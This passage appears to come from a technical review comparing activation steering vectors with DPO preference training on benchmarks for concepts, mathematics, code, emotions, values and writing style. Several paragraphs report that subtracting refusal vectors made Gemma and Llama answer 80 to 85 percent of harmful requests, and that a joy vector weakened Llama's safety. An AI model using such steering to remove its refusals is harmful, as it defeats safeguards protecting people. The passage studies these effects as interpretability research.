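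Wu and colleagues took the difference-of-means scores from the original AxBench study instead of rerunning the method. In the original AxBench data, examples with and without a concept answer different instructions, whereas both responses in a preference-training pair answer the same one. The researchers also searched 72 combinations of settings for each trained method on the Gemma 2 models. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since the score more than doubles.

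Bounhar and colleagues found a more mixed pattern on Gemma 2 2B. Their main task consists of questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. In the next table, the average difference in sparse-autoencoder features is included as an extracted counterpart to YaPO. Written answers are scored out of 10, and the last row averages scores for hallucination, wealth-seeking, jailbreaking and power-seeking.

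| Test | Unsteered | Difference of means | Sparse average | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice (%) | 24.1 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Arabic, multiple choice (%) | 19.3 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Portuguese, written | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, written | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Other behaviours | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.76 |

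In sparse coordinates, trained vectors did better than averaged ones in every row. In ordinary coordinates, BiPO was 12 points behind the difference of means on Portuguese multiple choice but well ahead on written answers. The difference of means also had the best average on the other behaviours. Sharma and Trivedi's multiple-choice tests gave similarly mixed results for a vector trained briefly with the DPO loss.

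### Better direction or better scale

The preference loss determines both the direction and the length of a trained vector. The length of a difference-of-means vector depends only on how far apart the means of the two groups of hidden states are, which may have little to do with how much steering is required. A trained vector can therefore outperform an extracted one at a multiplier of 1 just because its length suits that multiplier.

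This probably affected some of the results for written answers. The difference of means cut the Portuguese score from 5.49 to 2.60, which looks like damage from excessive steering strength. When Bounhar and colleagues varied the multiplier on multiple-choice questions, accuracy with the extracted vectors often collapsed above 0.5, while YaPO did best at 1.5 or 2. They interpret this as greater robustness, but a multiplier of 0.5 on a long vector can change the hidden state more than a multiplier of 2 on a short one, and they note that training absorbs the steering strength into the vector. Plotting accuracy against the size of the change in the hidden state would be a fairer comparison.

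BiPO's low scores on AxBench may come partly from its training strength as well as its loss. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO at a fixed strength of 1, but trained the RePS and next-token vectors with strengths drawn at random from 2 to 20. They report that random strengths made the results much less sensitive to other settings.

The gap between RePS and the difference of means is harder to explain by vector length. For each concept, AxBench picks the strength at which a method works best on five instructions, then scores the method at that strength on five others. A vector with the right direction but the wrong length should therefore still do well. The gap is still large, which suggests that training found a better direction for these concepts.

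A fair test would compare the preference losses of the extracted and trained vectors at the same KL divergence from the unsteered model, on pairs that were not used to build either vector. Choosing the strength that minimises the preference loss would not separate the effect of direction from that of scale, because vectors with different lengths and directions can have the same loss, as in the earlier three-token example.

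### Different directions, shared components

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) directly compared three refusal vectors at the same layer in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was a difference of means, the second was trained on the next-token loss, and the third was trained on the positive half of RePS.

The three vectors had nearly the same effect. Subtracting them made Gemma answer 80%, 84% and 80% of 100 harmful requests, in the order just given, and made Llama answer 85%, 83% and 81%. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so there is no sign that training helped. The layer used was the one where the difference of means worked best, which may have put the trained vectors at a slight disadvantage.

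Yet the vectors pointed in clearly different directions. Their pairwise cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42, which correspond to angles of 65 to 84 degrees. These similarities are still well above the value expected by chance, which is about 0.02 for vectors with 3,072 components, the size of Llama's hidden state.

Cheng and colleagues then asked whether the vectors acted through the same parts of the model. They estimated how much of each vector's effect passed through each connection between components above the steering layer. For each vector, they built a circuit from the most important connections, which together reproduced at least 85% of its effect on token predictions. On Gemma, the circuit for the difference-of-means vector contained about a tenth of all connections.

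About 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. If the connections were chosen at random, the overlap would be at most about 14%, because the largest circuit contained about 14% of all connections. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the other vectors, while random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%.

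Shared circuits are good evidence that the three vectors are functionally equivalent, but weaker evidence for a link with preference optimisation. Any change that makes a model refuse or comply may have to pass through the components that normally produce refusals. A vector found without any preference loss would then use the same circuit, as the next-token vector did. Comparing circuits for unrelated behaviours at the same layer would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, the only behaviour Cheng and colleagues studied.

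The trained vectors also depend on the extracted one through their training data. To obtain compliant answers to harmful requests, the researchers steered the model with the difference of means, and they trained the other two vectors partly on those answers. This should make the trained vectors behave more like the extracted one, so their similar effects are less surprising. It also makes the low cosines more striking, since training on answers produced with the extracted vector did not recover its direction.

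Wu and colleagues report high cosine similarities between RePS and next-token vectors for the same concept, which seems to conflict with the low values for refusal. The weight $w^+$ may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues multiplied the log-probability gap in this weight by a small constant, 0.02 for the chosen Gemma vector and 0.00001 for the Llama one. With the smaller constant, the weight is effectively always 1, and the loss simply compares the two answers' average log-probabilities. With the original weight, RePS is much closer to next-token training and should produce a more similar vector.

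A shared component could explain why the vectors have similar effects despite their low cosines. In a simple case, each vector is the sum of a component along one shared direction and a remainder of its own, and the remainders are perpendicular to one another. If the shared component makes up the same fraction of each vector's squared length, that fraction equals the cosine between any two of the vectors. Cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 would then mean that the shared component makes up 10% to 42% of each vector's squared length. That component could still produce most of the effect if later layers hardly respond to the remainders.

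Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with the three refusal vectors working through a shared component. On Gemma, they could set about 85% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the most important entries overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance. But Cai and colleagues' perpendicular vectors produced similar improvements with no shared component, so the refusal vectors may not depend on one either. Steering with only the shared component of the three refusal vectors, and then with only the remainders, would show which explanation is right.

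## How training-free steering and DPO compare in behaviour

Developers usually apply DPO to a model's weights, not to a single vector. Several studies compare these models with training-free steering. As with ProFS, steering often scores as well as DPO or better, but most of these studies did not give the two methods equal data and tuning.

### Mathematics and code

PALRS extracts a steering vector from 100 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to mathematics or coding questions. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) feed each answer to the model without its question and record the hidden state at a chat-template marker after the answer. They take the difference between the mean states for preferred and rejected answers, rescale it to the length of the preferred mean, and multiply it by a strength between 0.2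 and 0.8 before adding it to the model's hidden states.

La Cava and Tagarelli trained the same models with DPO and SimPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and compared PALRS with the best result from these three sizes. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved by the starting model, the better of the DPO and SimPO models, and the steered model, in that order. The middle figures are approximate because they are calculated from the relative gains reported in the paper.

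| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.18 / 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.60 |

Steering did at least as well as training in every case, but the table compares a strong edit with very light training. Training barely changed most of the models, and it made Mistral worse at mathematics. Even with 10,000 pairs, DPO made only about 39 updates, at a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The AdamW optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less per update, so the whole run could change a parameter by only about 0.00001.

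Steering was also tuned far more than DPO. For each model and task, La Cava and Tagarelli ran a grid search over token positions, layers, steering strengths and samples of 100 pairs. The trained baselines, including DPO, used fixed settings for each amount of data, though DPO had up to a hundred times as many pairs as steering.

La Cava and Tagarelli do not state which questions they used to score the grid search. If they used the benchmark questions, some of the gain comes from choosing a setting that scored well on them partly by chance. They treat gains that consistently exceed 2% as significant because 2% is the estimation error of the shortened benchmarks they used, but this threshold does not account for choosing the best setting in the search.

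Side effects were small on most models, with average changes of less than 1% on five general tests. They were larger on Llama 3.2 3B, where the mathematics vector lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 0.78 to 0.73, and the coding score from 0.60 to 0.56. La Cava and Tagarelli do not report equivalent figures for the trained models.

### Open-ended answers with equal data

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, gave steering and DPO the same preference pairs. Their method uses two sparse autoencoders, one at an early layer to describe the prompt and one at a later layer to edit the hidden states. From $N$ pairs it computes a table of associations between prompt features and answer features:

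$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_i(x_k)\left[\rho_j(x_k, y_k^+) - \rho_j(x_k, y_k^-)\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is unusually frequent in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of the answer's tokens on which feature $j$ is active. If a feature for filler phrases is active on 10% of the tokens in a preferred answer and 30% in the rejected one, that pair contributes −0.2 to the sum.

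For a new prompt, DSPA adds up the rows of $A$ for the 32 most frequent prompt features, finds the 16 answer features with the lowest totals, and weakens those features wherever they are active in the answer. Like the difference of means, $A$ contains no output probabilities. Unlike ProFS, DSPA depends on which answer people preferred. Swapping the answers in every pair reverses the sign of $A$, so DSPA would weaken the features that previously had the highest totals.

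The starting models had already had supervised training on conversations. Wedgwood and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, then repeated the comparison with 250. Other language models judged the answers, on a ten-point scale for MT-Bench and as a win rate for AlpacaEval. Each cell gives the starting model, DPO and DSPA:

| Model | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
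| Gemma 2 2B | 61,000 | 3.91 / 4.36 / 4.39 | 17.5 / 15.8 / 19.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 250 | 3.91 / 3.91 / 3.95 | 17.5 / 15.4 / 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61,000 | 4.39 / 5.05 / 5.02 | 21.1 / 17.4 / 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 250 | 4.39 / 4.10 / 4.82 | 21.1 / 16.5 / 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61,000 | 4.12 / 5.52 / 4.86 | 13.5 / 24.6 / 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 250 | 4.12 / 4.34 / 4.69 | 13.5 / 16.8 / 18.2 |

With all the data, DPO clearly outperformed DSPA on Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models. It also raised the model's TruthfulQA accuracy from 40.9% to 45.9%, compared with 42.4% for DSPA. On the Gemma models, the two methods were level on MT-Bench, and DSPA was ahead on AlpacaEval, where DPO lowered the scores.

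With 250 pairs, DSPA was ahead in all six comparisons. Increasing the data from 250 to 61,000 pairs on Qwen3-8B raised DPO's MT-Bench score by 1.18 and DSPA's by only 0.17. Steering can therefore beat DPO in an experiment with a few hundred pairs even where DPO would win with more data.

Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned DPO only lightly. They also examined DSPA's layer and strength settings for the Gemma models on MT-Bench, using a cheaper judge, so those models' MT-Bench scores come from questions that had already informed the settings.

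DSPA also relies on data beyond the 250 pairs, because the researchers fine-tuned its autoencoders on a separate collection of conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, with the cheaper judge, DSPA scored 3.48 with these autoencoders and 3.04 with the public versions.

### Discourse and style

To find out what DSPA changes, Wedgwood and colleagues listed the 50 features of Gemma 2 9B that $A$ most strongly marks for weakening and the 50 it most strongly marks for strengthening. A language model sorted them into categories. One category was discourse, meaning language that manages the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings. It included 34 of the features marked for weakening and 28 of those marked for strengthening, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one feature was directly about safety.

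Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that discourse and style largely account for the preference gains. The classification shows which features DSPA is likely to edit, but not which edits improve the score. A direct test would be to weaken only the discourse features, then only the others, as Ferrao and colleagues did when they switched off groups of features in their adapter. People also need to check the labels.

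Some results count against a purely stylistic explanation of the gains. Gemma 2 9B also improved on coding and mathematics questions, and the Gemma models' answers on AlpacaEval were slightly shorter than before, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. Wedgwood and colleagues did not examine whether DPO changes the same features.

### Emotions and personality

Some tests measure behaviour quite unlike the training examples. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct express a chosen emotion. Adding a difference-of-means vector at two middle layers produced the right emotion in 74.6% of free-text answers, compared with 57.8% for DPO. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, steering scored 98.6% and DPO 34.0%. Text quality was similar, with coherence at 3.8 out of 5 for both methods and fluency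 at 4.3 for steering and 4.5 for DPO.

However, the two methods learned from different data. The researchers derived the steering vector from Reddit comments with fine-grained emotion labels, and trained the model with DPO for 128 steps on shorter social media posts. These were the best of many settings, and DPO training was unstable. Prompting the model with instructions and examples worked better than either method, with 87.3% of free-text answers expressing the right emotion.

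For personality, the ranking depended on the kind of test. DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion but less well when the model described what it would do in a situation or wrote an essay. Steering at a few layers did better on those two tasks. The training data probably explain part of this, since they were yes-or-no questions about statements, a format much closer to a questionnaire than to an essay. The essay scores are also rather unreliable, because the classifier that produced them was right only 61% of the time on human essays.

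Steering had side effects on safety. Adding a vector for joy made Llama more willing to answer restricted requests, and adding one for anger made its language more toxic. Prompting the model to be joyful also weakened its safety, so the cause may be the emotion rather than steering.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report the same qualitative trends on Llama 3.1 70B. Every other model compared in this section has at most nine billion parameters, so there is little evidence about large models.

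### Values and writing style

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, used the same statements for both methods. They wrote 594 statements expressing values such as security or achievement, and had a language model write an opposing version of each. For each value, they trained a model with DPO to favour the opposing statements and extracted a difference-of-means vector to steer towards them. They chose the steering layer and when to stop DPO using only survey data, and did no tuning on the final test.

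The test consisted of 2,838 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Nie and colleagues measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one expected of somebody who cares less about the value in question. They steered either the attention output or the output of the whole block, and also fine-tuned models on numerical ratings of the original statements. The table gives the average movement in percentage points:

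| Model | DPO | Steering, attention | Steering, block | Fine-tuning on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 18.5 |

Neither DPO nor steering had much effect on average, and DPO moved Llama in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ratings worked far better, so survey data can influence these verdicts. DPO and steering are similar here mainly because neither carried over to the new task, which is poor evidence that they work in the same way.

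Results on writing style favoured steering more clearly. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired each user's texts with neutral texts that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same tasks. For each user, they computed a steering vector in Llama 2 7B Chat from the difference in mean activations between the two sets of texts, and trained a small adapter with DPO on the same pairs. They chose the steering layer and strength for each task on a validation set.

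On the tweet-rewriting task, the overlap between the model's text and the user's real text was 0.251 for the original model, 0.220 after DPO and 0.283 with steering. DPO scored below the original model on five of six tasks and below ordinary fine-tuning on all six. Likelihood displacement could help to explain DPO's low scores, because the measure depends on matching the user's own wording.

### Equal scores and different objectives

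In Nie and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 8B, DPO and attention steering differed by less than one point on average, but they had opposite effects on some topics. On posts about security, DPO moved verdicts 3.2 points the wrong way, while steering moved them 8.1 points the right way. On posts about universalism (concern for all people and for nature), DPO moved them 8.3 points the right way and steering moved them 0.4 points the wrong way. Two models that optimised the same reward equally well would not differ in this way.

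Even on a single question, a model's answer can be correct when its reasoning is wrong. In one of La Cava and Tagarelli's examples, a man has 30 teeth, and his dentist drills 4 and caps 7 more than he drills. The dentist treats 4 + 11 = 15 teeth, or 50% of them. The steered model subtracted 4 and 11 from 30, which happens to leave 15, and answered 50%. This counts as correct because GSM8K answers are scored only on the final number.

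Two models can also have the same win rate at very different distances from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of 100 answers to a prompt with equal probability, and judges rank the answers from 1 (worst) to 100 (best). One modified model draws two answers from the reference model and gives the better one. Another always gives the answer ranked 67. Both win about 67% of comparisons with the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

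The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.19 for the model that draws two answers and $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ for the one that always repeats itself. With the win rate as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-regularised objective is 0.65 for the model that draws two answers, 0.20 for the repetitive one and 0.50 for the unmodified reference model. The model that draws two answers is therefore better than the reference model on the objective from which DPO derives, and the repetitive model is worse, although the two have the same win rate.

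### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give both methods the same preference pairs and count any other data either needs, such as the conversations used to fine-tune DSPA's autoencoders. It would also tune both with similar effort and choose all settings on prompts that do not appear in the final test. Since DPO gains more from additional data, the test should cover several dataset sizes.

The researchers would then vary the steering strength, as well as DPO's $\beta$ and training length, and use each resulting model's own answers to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. Scoring those answers takes one additional pass through the reference model. Plotting quality against KL divergence for each method would show which gives higher quality at the same divergence. PALRS, for example, may have beaten DPO because it changed the models more.

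Two models with equal rewards at equal KL divergence can still differ, unless each has the highest reward possible at that divergence and that reward is below the overall maximum. If two such models differed, choosing between them at random for each answer would give the same average reward at a lower KL divergence. This would leave room to raise the reward further, so neither model could have had the highest reward possible at the original divergence.

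Comparing implicit rewards tests more directly whether the objectives agree. For pairs of answers that neither method has used, one can compute the difference in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between the two answers under both the steered model and the DPO model. If the methods optimise the same reward, these differences should be proportional across pairs, with the ratio depending only on how strongly each method weights the reward. Repeating the experiment with reversed preference labels would show whether the effects of both methods also reverse.

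None of these five studies gives KL divergences with its main results, so those results do not show which method does better at equal distance from the reference model. Entesari and colleagues measured KL divergence, but they compared steering methods with one another, not with DPO. Wedgwood and colleagues came closest to matching the data used by the two methods, with equal numbers of pairs at two dataset sizes. Nie and colleagues were the most careful to keep the final test separate from tuning.
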